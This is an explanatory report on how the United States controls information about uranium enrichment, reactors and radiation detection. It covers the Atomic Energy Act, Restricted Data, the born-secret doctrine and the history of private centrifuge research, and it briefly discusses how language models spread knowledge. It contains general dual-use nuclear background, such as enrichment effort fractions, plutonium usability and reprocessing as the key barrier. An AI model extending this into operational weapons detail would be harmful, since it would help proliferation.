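# Controls on Nuclear Enrichment, Reactor Design and Radiation Detection Information, and What Language Models Change

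## What makes knowledge about enrichment, reactors and detectors dual-use?

Dual-use information is knowledge that serves civil purposes and could also help make weapons. In the nuclear field, it mainly concerns enriching uranium, designing reactors and detecting radiation. Governments began to control this knowledge in the 1940s, and their rules are based on the assumption that it spreads through documents, machines and people. Language models, programs that learn from enormous quantities of text and answer questions in ordinary prose, are a new way for it to spread. Readers need some physics and a rough idea of what is secret to understand what these models might spread.

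### Uranium and enrichment

Natural uranium consists almost entirely of two isotopes, forms of the same element whose atoms differ in weight. Only 0.7% is uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Uranium-235 splits easily when a neutron strikes it, releasing energy and more neutrons, which can split further atoms in a chain reaction. Uranium-238 cannot sustain such a reaction by itself. A reactor keeps the reaction steady and uses the heat, while in a weapon the reaction grows out of control almost instantly. A few reactor types, such as the Canadian Candu, run on natural uranium, but most reactors and all uranium bombs need a higher share of uranium-235. Enrichment is the industrial process that raises that share.

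The two isotopes are chemically identical, so plants separate them by exploiting a difference in mass of about 1%. The first large American plants pumped a gaseous uranium compound through porous barriers, a method known as gaseous diffusion, and the last of them closed in 2013. Commercial plants now use gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders in which the heavier gas drifts towards the wall and the lighter gas stays nearer the centre. One centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so operators link many into a cascade, in which each stage passes slightly richer gas to the next. Several companies are also developing laser methods.

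Regulators classify enriched uranium by its share of uranium-235. Low-enriched uranium (LEU) contains less than 20%, and highly enriched uranium (HEU) contains 20% or more. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Uranium Enrichment, Explained* (2025), nearly all commercial reactor fuel is enriched to between 3% and 5%, while HEU is used mainly in naval reactors, nuclear weapons and some research reactors. Weapons-grade uranium usually means about 90%, but that figure is a convention. In Zahn's *What to know about Iran's uranium enrichment* (2026), Howard Hall, a professor of nuclear security, says there is "nothing magic" about it and that a crude weapon could use uranium of lower enrichment. The 20% threshold has more basis in physics, because a chain reaction needs more material as enrichment falls, until the quantity becomes impractical for a deliverable weapon.

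The same enrichment plant can serve fuel or weapons production, partly because both use the same machines. Centrifuges that make low-enriched uranium can also make highly enriched uranium, as the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) explains, and operators can rearrange a cascade for either purpose. The other reason is that most of the work comes early. Reaching 5% uranium-235 takes 70% of the effort needed to reach weapons grade, according to *A Little Enrichment Goes a Long Way* (2019), an infographic from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative.

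The infographic represents natural uranium as 1,000 gumballs, 7 red and 993 blue, and enrichment as removing blue ones. At reactor grade, 133 blue gumballs remain beside the 7 red. At weapons grade, only one blue gumball remains. Because the pile shrinks quickly, each later step handles much less material. A country that enriches uranium for reactor fuel has therefore already done most of the separation that a bomb requires. *Uranium Enrichment*, from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, gives this decline in effort as the reason enrichment is considered a sensitive technology and kept under tight international supervision.

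A state with enough weapons-grade uranium still needs other technologies and a separate body of knowledge to build a bomb. Most of the experts whose estimates Zahn collected thought Iran would need between several months and two years after reaching that point to produce a deliverable warhead.

Civil reactor fuel is meanwhile becoming more enriched. Many advanced reactor designs call for high-assay low-enriched uranium, or HALEU, which is enriched to between 5% and just under 20%. The lower part of that range, up to 10%, is called LEU+ and could let existing reactors run longer between refuellings. In November 2026 Urenco USA, which runs a centrifuge plant in New Mexico, announced its first cylinder of LEU+. This was the first commercial production in the Western world, according to World Nuclear News' *Urenco USA marks first commercial LEU+ production* (2026). All of this fuel is still legally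 low-enriched uranium, but the rule of thumb that commercial fuel stops at 5% is becoming outdated.

### Plutonium

Reactors offer a second route to weapon material that need not involve enrichment. Most of the uranium in reactor fuel is uranium-238. When a uranium-238 atom absorbs a neutron, it changes through a short series of nuclear reactions into plutonium-239, which splits as readily as uranium-235. Any reactor that burns ordinary uranium fuel therefore makes plutonium, whether or not its operators want any. The plutonium stays mixed with intensely radioactive waste in the spent fuel until someone extracts it chemically, a process called reprocessing.

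Specialists disagree about how worrying the plutonium from ordinary power stations is, but the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) makes the stronger case. It says that weapon designers prefer plutonium with more than 90% plutonium-239, but that the mixture in typical power-reactor fuel is usable even in a first-generation design. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2021) plays down the danger on the grounds that spent power-reactor fuel contains only about 1% fissile plutonium and that a useful quantity would take very long to accumulate. However, power stations discharge spent fuel by the tonne, so even 1% is a good deal of plutonium, and the main obstacle is separating it from the fuel by reprocessing. That is also why reprocessing know-how is among the most closely guarded in the civil industry.

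No choice of fuel entirely removes the proliferation risk of research reactors. Reactors that run on weapons-grade uranium produce little plutonium, but their fresh fuel can be used in a bomb. Non-proliferation officials have long urged reactors that use highly enriched uranium to switch to low-enriched or natural uranium. That fuel can't itself be used in a bomb, but it contains more plutonium once spent.

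American law calls these substances special nuclear material, which it defines as plutonium, uranium-233 (another fissile isotope that reactors can make) and uranium enriched in uranium-233 or uranium-235. Congress wrote this definition into the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and let the regulator, now the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), add other materials. The regulator has not added any, according to the NRC's *Special Nuclear Material*.

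### Detection

Unlike enrichment plants and reactors, radiation detectors produce no weapon material. Uranium and plutonium emit gamma rays whose energies are characteristic of each isotope. A detector turns this radiation into electrical signals, and an instrument that sorts the signals by energy can identify the isotope and sometimes estimate the enrichment. Hospitals, geologists and power stations depend on such equipment, as do customs officers looking for smuggled material and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects civil nuclear sites. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, one way to show that a programme is peaceful is to use monitors that measure enrichment inside a plant and report directly to the agency.

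Radiation detection information is weapon-related in two ways. Someone who knows exactly what a particular inspection system can and cannot detect is better able to get nuclear material past it. Detailed measurements of a real warhead, taken to verify disarmament, may also reveal how its makers built it.

### Material, equipment and information

Governments try to control nuclear material, equipment and information. Material is the easiest to keep track of. Under safeguards agreements with the IAEA, states declare their nuclear material and related facilities, and inspectors compare the declarations with what they find. Equipment is harder to track because centrifuges have many components, some of which have ordinary industrial uses, but customs officers can at least intercept shipments. The network of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan, which came to light in 2003, sold centrifuge technology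 across borders for years. According to an older NTI brief, this exposed how leaky many governments' export controls were.

Information can't be weighed or tracked by serial number. The person who shares it still has it, and nobody can take it back from the recipient. Iran is the clearest example. The 2015 nuclear agreement limited the country's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium so that making enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb would take at least a year. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019. American officials later judged that returning to the same limits would no longer restore the full year, because Iran's engineers had learned to operate better centrifuges. After the American and Israeli strikes of 2025 and 2026, the nuclear engineer Anna Erickson called it "genuinely unknown" whether Iran could still enrich, and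 named "the heads of engineers" among the places where the capacity might survive.

### Four groups of information

Not all information about these subjects has the same legal standing. It falls into four groups.

*Classified* information is secret by law, and only people with official clearance and a need for it may see it. In the United States, much classified nuclear information belongs to a special category, Restricted Data, which has its own rules. Federal regulations for gaseous diffusion plants (eCFR), which enrich uranium, require a plant to get a "security facility approval" before it may handle classified matter. The design of American submarine reactors is also classified, as is much of what a detector would record from an actual warhead.

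A citizen may hold *unclassified but restricted* information without clearance, but needs permission to pass it to certain foreigners. An American engineer who helps a foreign company design a power reactor without government authorisation may be breaking the law, even if none of the documents involved are classified. Export rules for some advanced detectors work in a similar way.

*Commercially confidential* information belongs to a company, which protects it from competitors with contracts and trade-secret law. The enrichment industry is unusually strict. Urenco, which has plants in Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States, withholds its centrifuge technology from the countries that host its plants and from its other shareholders, according to the World Nuclear Association. Eurodif, an earlier French enrichment venture with five national owners, including Iran, entitled its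 partners to some of the product but gave them no access to the process. Reactor vendors guard their fuel test results, and instrument makers guard their detector software, for more ordinary business reasons.

Anyone can read published information. The NRC's online *Backgrounder on Uranium Enrichment* explains how centrifuges separate isotopes, includes a schematic drawing, and lists which plants hold licences. University textbooks cover reactor physics, and any student can read how a Geiger counter works.

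Information about a subject rarely all falls into one group. Encyclopaedias explain the principle of the centrifuge, while the engineering drawings of a modern machine may be both classified and a trade secret. The boundaries also move, because officials declassify old facts and companies publish what no longer gives them an advantage. So how specific an item of nuclear knowledge is matters far more than its subject.

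### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Knowledge in all four groups can also be either explicit or tacit. Explicit knowledge is what people can write down and pass on without loss, such as a formula, a specification or a manual. Tacit knowledge is skill that comes with practice and is hard to put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea in the 1950s, later summed it up by saying that we can know more than we can tell. A manual may list every step in running a plant and still leave out how an experienced operator hears that a machine is about to fail, since the operator may not be able to describe it.

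The distinction matters because secrecy directly protects only explicit knowledge, such as the contents of a document. Tacit knowledge needs less protection, since a rival has to build it by trial and error or hire somebody who has it. What Iran's engineers learned from years of running centrifuges was at least partly tacit. Historians and sociologists who have studied weapon programmes disagree about how much of nuclear work is tacit. Anything that makes written knowledge easier to find and understand is a serious matter if that knowledge is most of what a newcomer lacks, but much less so if the main obstacle is lack of practice.

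### Language models

A language model begins as a very large set of numbers, called weights, with random values. During training, a computer gives the model passages of text, has it predict the next fragment of a word, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Developers repeat this an enormous number of times over books, scientific papers, websites and computer code. To predict technical prose well, the weights have to capture much of its subject matter, and the finished model can explain, combine and apply what it absorbed. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, work through problems and decline some requests. The model does not store the training texts as files, although it can sometimes reproduce passages almost word for word, and nobody can simply find a given fact among the weights and delete it.

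Control over a model's use depends on who holds its weights. A hosted model runs on computers belonging to its developer or a business partner. Users reach it over the internet, and the company can filter their questions and the model's answers, keep records, close accounts or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone with sufficient hardware can download them, run the model privately and train it further. The developer then cannot see the questions or recall the copies, just as it could not recall any other information that has got out.

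## Which enrichment and reactor information is classified?

The United States is the best-documented case of nuclear secrecy because its government publishes its classification statute, the regulation that implements it, a history of declassification decisions and parts of the guides that reviewers use. American law originally classified nearly all information about enrichment and reactors. Officials later declassified almost all the information about civilian power reactors but withheld most details about enrichment, naval propulsion and the production of weapons material.

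### The Atomic Energy Acts

During the Second World War the Manhattan Project, the US Army's programme to build the atomic bomb, kept almost all its work secret. After the war, universities and companies pressed for the work to be released. In November 1945 the project's head, General Leslie Groves, asked the physicist Richard Tolman to propose which information could be declassified. The army published the resulting guide for reviewers in March 1946, according to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions 1946 to the Present* (2001).

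Congress was meanwhile working on a permanent law. The first bill, which Senator Brien McMahon introduced in December 1945, would have left basic science free and restricted only related technical information. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, by the classification specialist Arvin Quist, explains that the drafters found it too hard to separate the two. News of Soviet spying in the United States and Canada also strengthened the case for tight control. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 therefore covered both kinds of information and created the category of Restricted Data.

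The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 replaced the first law and is still in force. Its definition of Restricted Data takes in all data on three subjects:

1. the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons
2. the production of special nuclear material
3. the use of that material to produce energy

Data that officials have declassified or moved to another category falls outside the definition.

Enrichment falls under the second part, because special nuclear material includes uranium enriched in uranium-235. The law sets no minimum enrichment and makes no exception for peaceful purposes, so the second part covers centrifuge plants that make power-station fuel as well as those that make material for bombs. It also covers reactors built to make plutonium for weapons. Power reactors fall under the third part, since they draw energy from enriched uranium and plutonium. The phrase "all data" is so broad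 that, without later declassification, it would cover much of an ordinary textbook on reactor engineering.

### Secret until declassified

Most American government secrets become classified when an authorised official decides they should be. These secrets are called National Security Information, and presidents regulate them by executive order. Information that fits the definition of Restricted Data, by contrast, belongs to that category from the moment it originates, according to Quist, and the government can only remove it. This doctrine, known as "born secret", covers even what private people discover. The government relied on this doctrine in court in 1979.

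Section 142 of the Act requires the responsible agency to decide from time to time which Restricted Data it can publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security", and then to remove that data from the category. *42 U.S.C. § 2162* also requires the agency to keep Restricted Data under continuous review. The 1946 Act had allowed release only if publication would not adversely affect defence and security, a severe test, since almost any disclosure might do some harm. The "undue risk" test lets officials weigh harm against benefit. Congress also added industrial progress and public understanding to the law's reasons for spreading information, and Quist attributes much of the later declassification to those additions.

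The agency was originally the Atomic Energy Commission. In 1975 its work passed to the NRC and to a research administration that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. The Department now uses a regulation, 10 CFR Part 1045, to decide what leaves the category. It first issued the regulation in the late 1990s and rewrote it in *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018).

Part 1045 softens the automatic rule a little. Under the definitions in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Introduction* to the part, new information within the scope of the Act is presumed secret until the Director of the Department's Office of Classification makes an "initial determination". *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI* (Restricted Data and two related categories), also in the Code, lists the criteria for that decision. The Director considers whether the information is so widely known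 that classifying it would make the system look absurd, and whether it would help another state or a terrorist group obtain a weapon. The Director also considers possible harm to foreign relations and the benefits of publication for education, economic growth and public debate. If significant doubt remains about the need for secrecy, the Director cannot classify the information. Officials also may not use classification to hide violations of law, avoid embarrassment, restrain competition or withhold information that concerns only health, safety or the environment.

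Quist thought an earlier version of the significant-doubt rule was legally dubious. In his reading, Congress itself had made the information secret, so an official could decide whether a fact fell within the definition but not whether to classify it. The Department kept the rule anyway. The disagreement matters more to lawyers than to engineers, because under either view anyone who produces something new within the scope of the Act has to protect it until the Department rules on it.

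### The opening of power reactors

Before 1954 few private companies saw Restricted Data unless they were doing defence work. That changed because American industry wanted to build power stations and because President Eisenhower, in his December 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, told the United Nations that the United States would share peaceful nuclear technology. The 1946 Act was based on the assumption that helping a country build reactors also helped it build bombs. The 1954 Act, as Quist describes it, supported such help and relied on safeguards to keep the material out of weapons. In passing it, Congress accepted some risk that a recipient would cheat.

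The law allows officials to share classified information without declassifying it. From April 1955 the Commission gave companies access permits that let them use Restricted Data on civil applications in their own business. It also introduced a lower clearance for staff who needed only the least sensitive material. The President may authorise similar sharing with other countries under a formal agreement. Section 144 of the Act (*International cooperation* in the U.S. Code) permits exchanges on civilian reactors and the production of special nuclear material, but excludes weapon design and fabrication from this kind of cooperation.

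Declassification went further by making the information available to everyone. In August 1955 the Commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, surprised delegates at a Geneva conference by handing over eight volumes of technical data. The first volume described six types of American reactor, according to a newspaper report from the time, *Industrial Use of Atom*.

The Commission opened civilian reactor information quickly, according to the Department of Energy's history. In 1953 it released some data that companies needed to judge whether power reactors were feasible, and in 1955 it released more, along with information on research reactors. The main decision, in 1956, opened all information necessary to design, build and operate civilian power reactors, and also the chemical processing of their used fuel. In 1961 the Commission opened all work that originated in the civilian reactor field for civilian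 purposes, provided that it incorporated no classified information from elsewhere. An engineer who designs a new power reactor today therefore normally does unclassified work from the start.

Controlled fusion, the attempt to get energy by joining light atoms, went through the same change even faster. In 1955 the government would disclose only its interest in the subject and the locations of the work. By 1959 it had declassified all information on controlled fusion.

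The 1956 decision did not declassify information that applied mainly to military propulsion, to reactors producing weapons material or to a small power reactor for the army. These exceptions depended more on a reactor's use than on its physics. In 1958, for example, the Commission declassified information on a pressurised-water reactor for a merchant ship, but kept the details of the navy's submarine reactors secret, although they were cooled in the same general way.

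The government was much slower to declassify information about reactors that made plutonium for weapons. The main secret was often how much plutonium they had produced, which a foreign government could use to estimate the number of American warheads. In 1989 the Department released the plutonium output of the Hanford site in Washington State for 1944 to 1960, and in 1992 it released figures for later years. In 1993 it released the total for weapons-grade plutonium from the Savannah River site in South Carolina.

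### The present boundary

Part 1045 now contains two lists, one of subjects that officials should presume classified and one of subjects they should presume unclassified. The table shows the Code of Federal Regulations entries on enrichment and reactors.

| Subject | Presumed open | Presumed secret |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment and other production of nuclear material | General descriptions of processes and the theory of how they work | Details of critical steps or components |
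| Civilian power reactors | Reactor technology and the fuel cycle, except enrichment | No general presumption |
| Military reactors, especially naval ones | No general presumption | Features that civilian power reactors neither share nor require |
| Reprocessing of used fuel | The technology itself | Classified production rates or inventories |

The presumptions are only a starting point. A new fact about enrichment theory could still turn out to be secret, and officials could release an old fact about a centrifuge component. The 2001 history lists declassified facts about the electromagnetic, diffusion, centrifuge and laser methods of separating isotopes, and the Federation of American Scientists, which campaigns for less secrecy, reports that the Department has also released some historical data on American centrifuges. But in 2001 officials ruled that a privately developed laser enrichment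 process contained Restricted Data.

The different treatment of enrichment and power reactors makes sense because an enrichment plant can make weapons material directly, whereas plutonium from a power reactor still needs reprocessing. When officials reviewed records that other agencies had released by mistake, they judged that the information on gaseous diffusion would be easiest for a country seeking its first weapon to use.

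This reasoning doesn't explain why reprocessing itself has been largely unclassified since the 1950s. Other controls, chiefly commercial confidentiality and the Part 810 rules on passing unclassified nuclear technology to foreigners, restrict information about it more than classification does.

### Naval propulsion and the historical records guide

Reviewers need more detail than the two lists provide, so they use classification guides, which list specific facts and state whether each is classified and at what level. Most guides are not public. One exception is the *Historical Records Declassification Guide* of October 2005, which the Department of Energy (2006) released, with deletions, to Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists after a freedom of information request.

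The guide covers old documents containing National Security Information. The government automatically declassifies most such records after 25 years, and the guide identifies what the Department may keep classified for longer. It doesn't apply to Restricted Data, which has no expiry date. But many of its topics are so closely related to Restricted Data that the guide warns reviewers to look for it.

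The Department found 15 areas that needed protection beyond 25 years, including security at nuclear sites, the transport of weapons and nuclear material, lost weapons, naval propulsion and space reactors. Environmental and safety information and records of radiation experiments on human beings are open.

Under the guide's chapter on naval propulsion, reviewers may release general reactor theory, individual workers' radiation exposure, and the facts that ships' reactors use pressurised water as a coolant and that the navy is studying a long-lived core. They must withhold the core's design and operating conditions, how manufacturers make the fuel, and the choice of materials for particular uses. Secrecy also covers the steam plant, including its noise record, although the steam plant would be the least sensitive part of a civilian power station. The guide's two reasons for secrecy are that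 the information would help other countries build nuclear-powered warships and could reveal what American ships can do.

Information covered by the guide often stays classified until a particular event instead of a set date. For example, a description of a security system stays classified until the Department stops using the system. Officials can then declassify old material without exposing systems still in use.

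Even the published copy omits some passages. The Department argued that terrorists could use them to learn how it protects information and get around that protection. An outsider can therefore tell roughly what is classified, but not always whether a particular fact is.

### How officials review a document

American officials distinguish between facts, which they call information, and the documents that contain them. When the Department declassifies a fact, it doesn't automatically release every report that contains it. Someone has to read each report first, because it may contain other secrets. The procedure is in another subpart of the regulation, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Classifying and Declassifying Matter Containing RD, FRD, or TFNI*.

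An engineer at a government laboratory who writes a report on centrifuges must mark it as a working paper and, until it is reviewed, protect it at the highest level it might need. The report must be formally reviewed if it leaves the group that produced it, goes into permanent files or remains in use for more than 180 days.

The reviewer is a derivative classifier, a specialist who applies the Department's existing classification decisions and cannot make new ones. According to *A Handbook for Derivative Classifiers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Sinkula 2018), candidates there must complete training, pass a test and receive a written appointment. Classifiers may review documents only in their own field. They compare the report with the relevant guide, a classification bulletin or, in some cases, an earlier document in which each passage is marked separately.

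If no guidance covers the information, the classifier can't decide whether it is classified. The classifier sends the question to an official who manages Restricted Data for the agency, and that official forwards it to the Director of the Office of Classification. The Director has 30 days to say whether existing guidance covers the information, and must give the result of any new determination within 90 days of receiving the document. In the meantime, the agency must treat the document as at least Secret.

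Secret is the middle of three classification levels. Officials apply Top Secret where disclosure could cause "exceptionally grave damage" to national security, Secret where it could cause serious damage, and Confidential where it could cause undue risk. The level is separate from the category, so a document can be Confidential Restricted Data or Secret National Security Information. The finished report shows its level and category, the classifier's identity and the guidance used. If it contains Restricted Data, it has no declassification date.

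Formerly Restricted Data is a separate category that, despite its name, is still classified. The 1954 Act created it for information that mainly concerns the military use of weapons, such as facts about deployment. The Departments of Energy and Defense must agree to move information into this category. Soldiers can then see it with ordinary military clearances, but the government can't share it with another country without the kind of agreement that Restricted Data requires. Under the U.S. Code, the two departments may also return weapon-design information to the Restricted Data category.

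A third category, Transclassified Foreign Nuclear Information, lets intelligence agencies handle information on other countries' nuclear programmes more easily. The Code of Federal Regulations excludes one enrichment programme by name, the Tripartite Gas Centrifuge, which Britain, Germany and the Netherlands developed together.

#### Combinations of unclassified facts

A reviewer may classify a document even when every fact in it is unclassified. One of the two ways the regulation provides for this is classification by association, which applies when combining unclassified facts in a particular way reveals a secret. For instance, the name of a material and the name of a reactor may each be unclassified, while a sentence that connects them is classified.

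Under classification by compilation, a large collection of similar unclassified items may become classified because of what its author selected, how the author organised it or how complete it is. A classifier may make this decision only if a guide covers that kind of compilation. Otherwise the Director must decide. Sinkula notes that a document classified in this way must carry a warning against using it as a source for classifying other documents, since its individual passages may all be harmless.

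The rule makes sense when a specialist spends months assembling scattered reports, because the finished collection can save a rival the same work. But it is hard to apply consistently because reviewers have no formula for deciding how many open facts make a collection classified. People who have never seen the classification guides are unlikely to guess correctly.

#### Published secrets and challenges

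Publication doesn't by itself declassify information. A newspaper or foreign journal may print information that is still Restricted Data, and a government author who repeats it must submit the new document for review. Under a "no comment" policy, officials neither confirm nor deny that published information is accurate or secret, because denying some stories would make silence about others look like confirmation. So a researcher who finds a plausible centrifuge drawing online usually can't learn from the government whether it is real.

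People with access to Restricted Data may challenge a classification they think is wrong, and the rules forbid retaliation against them. The agency has 60 days to give a first response, and the challenger may appeal to the Director if they get no answer within 180 days. Members of the public can also propose that the Department declassify something, but they must describe information they often haven't seen.

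### Protection without classification

The design of a civilian power reactor might be public, but its operator still had good reason to hide the positions of guards and the equipment a saboteur would attack. In the late 1970s the NRC couldn't classify these details as National Security Information because they belonged to private companies rather than a government programme. Congress solved this problem in 1980 by adding Section 147 to the Atomic Energy Act.

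The resulting category, Safeguards Information, covers a licensee's detailed measures for protecting special nuclear material and the security and location of equipment vital to safety. People don't need a security clearance to see it, but a plant may share it only with those who need it and whom it has found trustworthy. The legal test is whether disclosure "could reasonably be expected" to have a significant adverse effect. According to Quist, Congress chose this wording over an early draft's "could have", which would have let the NRC withhold almost anything, and over "likely", which seemed too strict because officials would have had to show that harm was more probable than not.

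In 1981, at the Department of Energy's request, Congress added Section 148 for the government's own defence-related nuclear sites. It created a category called Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information, which covers the design of certain production and reactor facilities, their security measures and some declassified information about weapons. Information qualifies if its release could reasonably be expected to make theft, sabotage or the illegal production of weapons significantly more likely. The layout of a government enrichment building may therefore be withheld from the public even if nothing in it meets the standard for classification.

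Both categories are fairly narrow. Safeguards Information doesn't cover the physics of a power reactor or the general design of its cooling system. Neither category gives officials a general power to withdraw published nuclear science.

### Penalties and injunctions

The Act creates separate offences, listed in the U.S. Code under *The Public Health and Welfare*, for communicating, receiving, tampering with and disclosing Restricted Data. The punishment depends largely on intent. Someone who communicates the data in order to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage can go to prison for life. Acquiring the data, or removing or destroying documents, with the same intent can also bring a life sentence. The maximum for communicating the data is ten years if the person lacked that intent but had reason to believe the data would be used that way.

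The disclosure offence requires no such intent and carries a much lighter penalty, a fine of up to $12,500 with no prison term. It applies to current and former government employees, contractors and licensees who knowingly give Restricted Data to someone not authorised to receive it. Contractors may also face civil penalties for security violations, and employees can lose their clearances and jobs. Officials who misclassify information, negligently or deliberately, can in principle also be sanctioned.

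A private author who has never held a clearance and publishes out of scientific or political interest may lack the intent that the serious offences require. In such a case, an injunction is more useful to the government. The Act lets the Attorney General ask a federal court to order a person not to commit an imminent violation. The government has used this power against an unwilling publisher once, in 1979, when it tried to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb.

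### Rule changes in 2025 and 2026

The Atomic Energy Act's definition of Restricted Data did not change in 2025 or 2026, but the regulations around it nearly got expiry dates. In April 2025 President Trump ordered several agencies to make many of their energy regulations expire unless officials renewed them. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), published in May, proposed that Part 1045 expire after five years, along with Part 1016, which tells companies with access permits how to protect Restricted Data. It proposed only one year for most of the other regulations on its list, including Part 824, the procedure for fining contractors over lapses in classified security. The Department said the longer period was needed to protect its staff, materials and information.

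Critics objected that rules might expire without the public comment the Department had promised. The Department withdrew the measure on 9 July 2026, four days before it was due to take effect, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). An identical proposal remained pending, with no date set for a decision.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission went ahead with its own version, *The Sunset Rule*, which took effect on 8 January 2026 and put conditional expiry dates into certain provisions of its regulations. The amended parts include Part 73, which contains the requirements for Safeguards Information, and Part 95, which governs classified information held by licensees.

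If Part 1045 expired, enrichment secrets would still be Restricted Data under the Act, and past declassification decisions would presumably stand. The Department would lose the published lists of what is normally open, the deadlines for decisions and the rule favouring release when there is significant doubt about the need to classify. Engineers and researchers would find it harder to know which new work they could publish.

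## Can the government make secret what private people work out for themselves?

The government says it can, at least for atomic energy. Under the born secret doctrine, it claims control of Restricted Data even when the discoverer has never held a clearance or seen a secret document. For most of the doctrine's history, officials have applied it in quiet negotiations with companies that gave in. The one dispute that led to a full court battle ended before any appeal court could rule.

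### The argument from the text

The case for the doctrine starts with the words "all data" in the definition of Restricted Data, which set no limit on who produces the data. The category of ordinary national security secrets is narrower. President Carter's 1978 classification order barred officials from classifying the results of non-government research unless the researcher had drawn on classified information or the government had acquired a proprietary interest in the work.

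History explains some of the difference. During the war, almost all American nuclear knowledge came out of one secret project, so in practice it was secret from the start. Richard Hewlett, then the Department of Energy's chief historian, argues that the 1946 Act wrote this situation into law. His study appears in the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). The Atomic Energy Commission then treated the doctrine as a working assumption, although its staff almost never used the phrase.

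Congress also appears to have known about private discoveries. Robert Patterson, the Secretary of War, told senators in 1946 that the Espionage Act did not stop people from passing on militarily valuable information that private persons had developed. If Congress meant to close that gap, the new law had to reach private work. In 1947 Attorney General Tom Clark found "considerable indication" that the law did, but admitted that applying it to private activities was difficult. He suggested that Congress remove the doubt by adding words such as "whatever the source of origin". The Commission passed his letter to the responsible congressional committee, but nothing happened.

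In a 1979 brief quoted in a New York Law Journal column, the government added that the doctrine was "not so surprising" because Congress, when it adopted the doctrine, had just made the production of fissionable material a government monopoly. That is a fair point about the 1946 Act, but a weaker one about the 1954 Act, which invited private companies into the field.

Mary Cheh, a law professor at George Washington University, reached the opposite conclusion about the same statute in a 1980 article that the House committee reprinted. She found that members of Congress had nearly always talked about Restricted Data as something the government held and gave out. One section of the 1954 Act lets the Commission protect data "received by any person" in connection with an authorised activity, and someone who works something out alone has not received it. Another section bars the Commission from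 restricting information beyond the power the law grants. She also relied on *Greene v. McElroy*, a 1959 Supreme Court decision that courts should not read an unclear law as authorising something of doubtful constitutionality.

Cheh also argued that, even if private discoveries are Restricted Data, the people who make them are subject only to the offences that require intent or reason to believe that harm will follow, and that the government cannot also make them obtain clearances and follow its security rules. A company's engineers could then discuss their own invention with each other without official permission. If the security rules did apply, as Quist points out, a person could create Restricted Data and then have no right to possess it.

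### Private centrifuges

The Commission first used the doctrine against a publisher in 1950, when it asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. According to Quist, the magazine removed several sentences and destroyed the printing plates for them, along with 3,000 copies it had already printed. Bethe had worked on the wartime bomb project, so the episode did not really test whether the law covered private thought.

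The centrifuge raised the question in earnest. By 1960 several American companies wanted to develop it to enrich uranium, and private firms in Western Europe had done much of the recent research. American industry would fall behind if the Commission refused, but agreeing might one day allow small, easily hidden plants to make weapon material cheaply. Hewlett recounts that the Commission decided to admit the companies to its access permit programme, provided they accepted its security rules.

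The staff first noted that the permit rules would not apply to a company that did not want to see any government secrets, then changed their minds. The regulation that took effect in April 1961 applied to centrifuge work "irrespective of whether access to the Commission's Restricted Data information is desired". The Commission was implicitly claiming that private centrifuge research would inevitably produce secrets.

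By 1964 the Commission's contractors were well ahead of private industry, and the staff proposed ending the companies' access to government centrifuge data. The companies could continue on their own under a new regulation, Part 26, which would require a permit to pass on what a later draft called "Private Restricted Data". The staff considered banning all private exchange of centrifuge data but rejected the idea because a ban would raise most sharply the question of whether the government was taking property without due process or compensation.

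The Department of Justice objected to Part 26. In June 1965 Wayne Barrett, one of its lawyers, told the Commission that the department was not satisfied that the Act applied to private data at all. He reasoned that controlling private work was a drastic step, and that Congress would have plainly said so if it had meant the Act to do this. The Commission's lawyer, Franklin Parks, conceded that Barrett's points had "substantial merit" but argued that the Act had to be read as a whole, in light of the fear about the bomb that had produced it. The department eventually accepted Part 26 on condition that the Commission remove the regulation's references to criminal penalties.

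The proposal met more resistance when the Commission published it in 1967. The New York City Bar Association called the absence of the word "governmental" from the definition "fragile support" for such a limit on private people. It added that Congress had never faced the issue, because important private research began only after 1954. The American Civil Liberties Union objected that the rule was a prior restraint, which would stop people from speaking instead of punishing them afterwards. The Commission's lawyers tried to answer complaints that the rule was vague by defining the secrets more precisely, but its staff then complained that this left loopholes. In January 1969 the commissioners sent the legal questions out for more study, and the regulation never took effect.

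In the mid-to-late 1960s the Commission asked four firms that had begun centrifuge work under access permits to stop, and according to Quist they complied, so the companies did not get a ruling either. The government thus ended private centrifuge research while its own lawyers doubted that the law allowed it to control such work. The firms were poor candidates for a test case, since they had accepted permits and would want government business later.

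### Lasers and fusion pellets

In late 1969 KMS Industries, a research company in Michigan, approached the Commission about using powerful lasers to set off fusion in small pellets of fuel. The work had possible uses in weapon design. Because Part 26 did not exist, the Commission returned to a method from the 1950s, a contract that involved no payment but in which the company accepted secrecy rules. The Commission's staff had earlier considered such contracts as a substitute for Part 26, but its General Counsel had rejected them, arguing that government directs people and does not negotiate its authority with them.

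One of the company's inventors, Keith Brueckner, did go to court, but over a patent. The government put a secrecy order on his 1970 application for fusion fuel pellets and lifted it in 1974. The Patent Office then refused the patent because the Act forbids patents on inventions useful solely in atomic weapons. An appeal court reversed that decision in 1980 because the invention had civil uses. The Department of Energy took Brueckner's side. The judges did not have to decide whether the secrecy had been lawful.

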